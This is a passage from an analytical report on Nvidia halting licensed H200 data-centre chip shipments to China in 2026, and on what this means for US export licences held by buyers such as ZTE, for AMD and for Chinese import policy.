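The bank Jefferies estimated that the rule would cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026). Licensed sales to China, at $2.4 billion a quarter, would come to less than $10 billion a year. If Jefferies is roughly right, Chinese companies were getting several times as much of Nvidia's computing power through foreign data centres as through H200 licences. Kress said the rule would not reduce Nvidia's total revenue, because other customers were waiting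 for its newest chips.

### Nvidia stops shipping

Kress announced the halt on the same call as the sales figures, the day after BIS released the rule. "We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China," she said, according to Reuters. She added that Nvidia had no current plans for further shipments and had left these products out of its forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

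The statement that shipments had stopped was new, but Nvidia had already left China out of its forecasts in February and May, when it was still trying to make the sales. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) describes the new forecast as excluding all Chinese data-centre revenue, but Kress said only that it excluded licensed Hopper products.

Nvidia most likely halted because the chips were not getting into China. If 600,000 H200s really were waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had no commercial reason to send more. It would have paid a 25% tariff on each additional chip, which it could not reclaim, without knowing when the customer could use the chip. Nvidia could also sell its newer chips elsewhere without these problems.

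Politics could explain the timing. Huang had been the main advocate of selling to China, and had resigned the week before over a scandal that included claims of a security risk. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia also said its board had set up a committee to oversee export-control compliance. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A company in that position might well give up 2% of its data-centre revenue to reassure Congress.

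The November rule is a weaker explanation. It does not forbid licensed sales to China, and it should have increased Chinese demand for licensed chips by making foreign data centres harder to use.

Nvidia's board brought Huang back later in November, which removed one possible reason for the halt. Nvidia does not appear to have announced any change to the halt by early December.

### The present status of the licences

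Nvidia's decision to stop shipping does not cancel a US licence, and BIS does not appear to have announced revoking or suspending any of the H200 licences. If the licence covering ZTE Kangxun dates from 2026 and runs for the usual four years, it is probably valid until 2030. Nvidia could resume shipments under it without a new application, provided the licence's conditions are met and the Chinese government lets the chips in.

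The licence is of little use to ZTE for now, because ZTE cannot make Nvidia ship and cannot use the licence to buy from another chipmaker. A distributor might still have H200s, since Kress was speaking only about Nvidia's own shipments. If customers or distributors already own some of the chips in Hong Kong, the halt may not stop those chips from going to the mainland. The chips would still need Chinese approval, and ZTE could receive them only if its licence covered that distributor and that route.

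AMD's position is less clear. Kress's statement does not apply to AMD, and the January rule treats AMD's MI325X the same as the H200. BIS had approved at least 300,000 AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, but AMD does not appear to have announced a halt or disclosed how many it has delivered. Reuters reported ZTE's clearance only for the H200, so ZTE would probably need a separate licence to buy from AMD.

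The Chinese government does not seem to have responded publicly to Nvidia's halt. Earlier in the month, the industry ministry and the state planning agency had not answered Reuters' questions about the Hong Kong stockpile. The halt did not conflict with their import policy, which already kept most H200s out, and it spared them having to refuse the chips openly.

Reuters reported in October that the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 and comply with US export limits. At list prices the orders came to more than $35 billion, or about 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. The Chinese government could still block delivery, as it did with the H200. But these cards would be simpler for ZTE to buy than H200s, because the seller would not have to rely on a licence that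 Nvidia has stopped using.

The Bureau of Industry and Security is due to end its suspension of the affiliates rule on 10 January 2027. This is the next scheduled change to US rules that could affect the approved buyers, though ZTE probably falls outside the rule because of its ownership.
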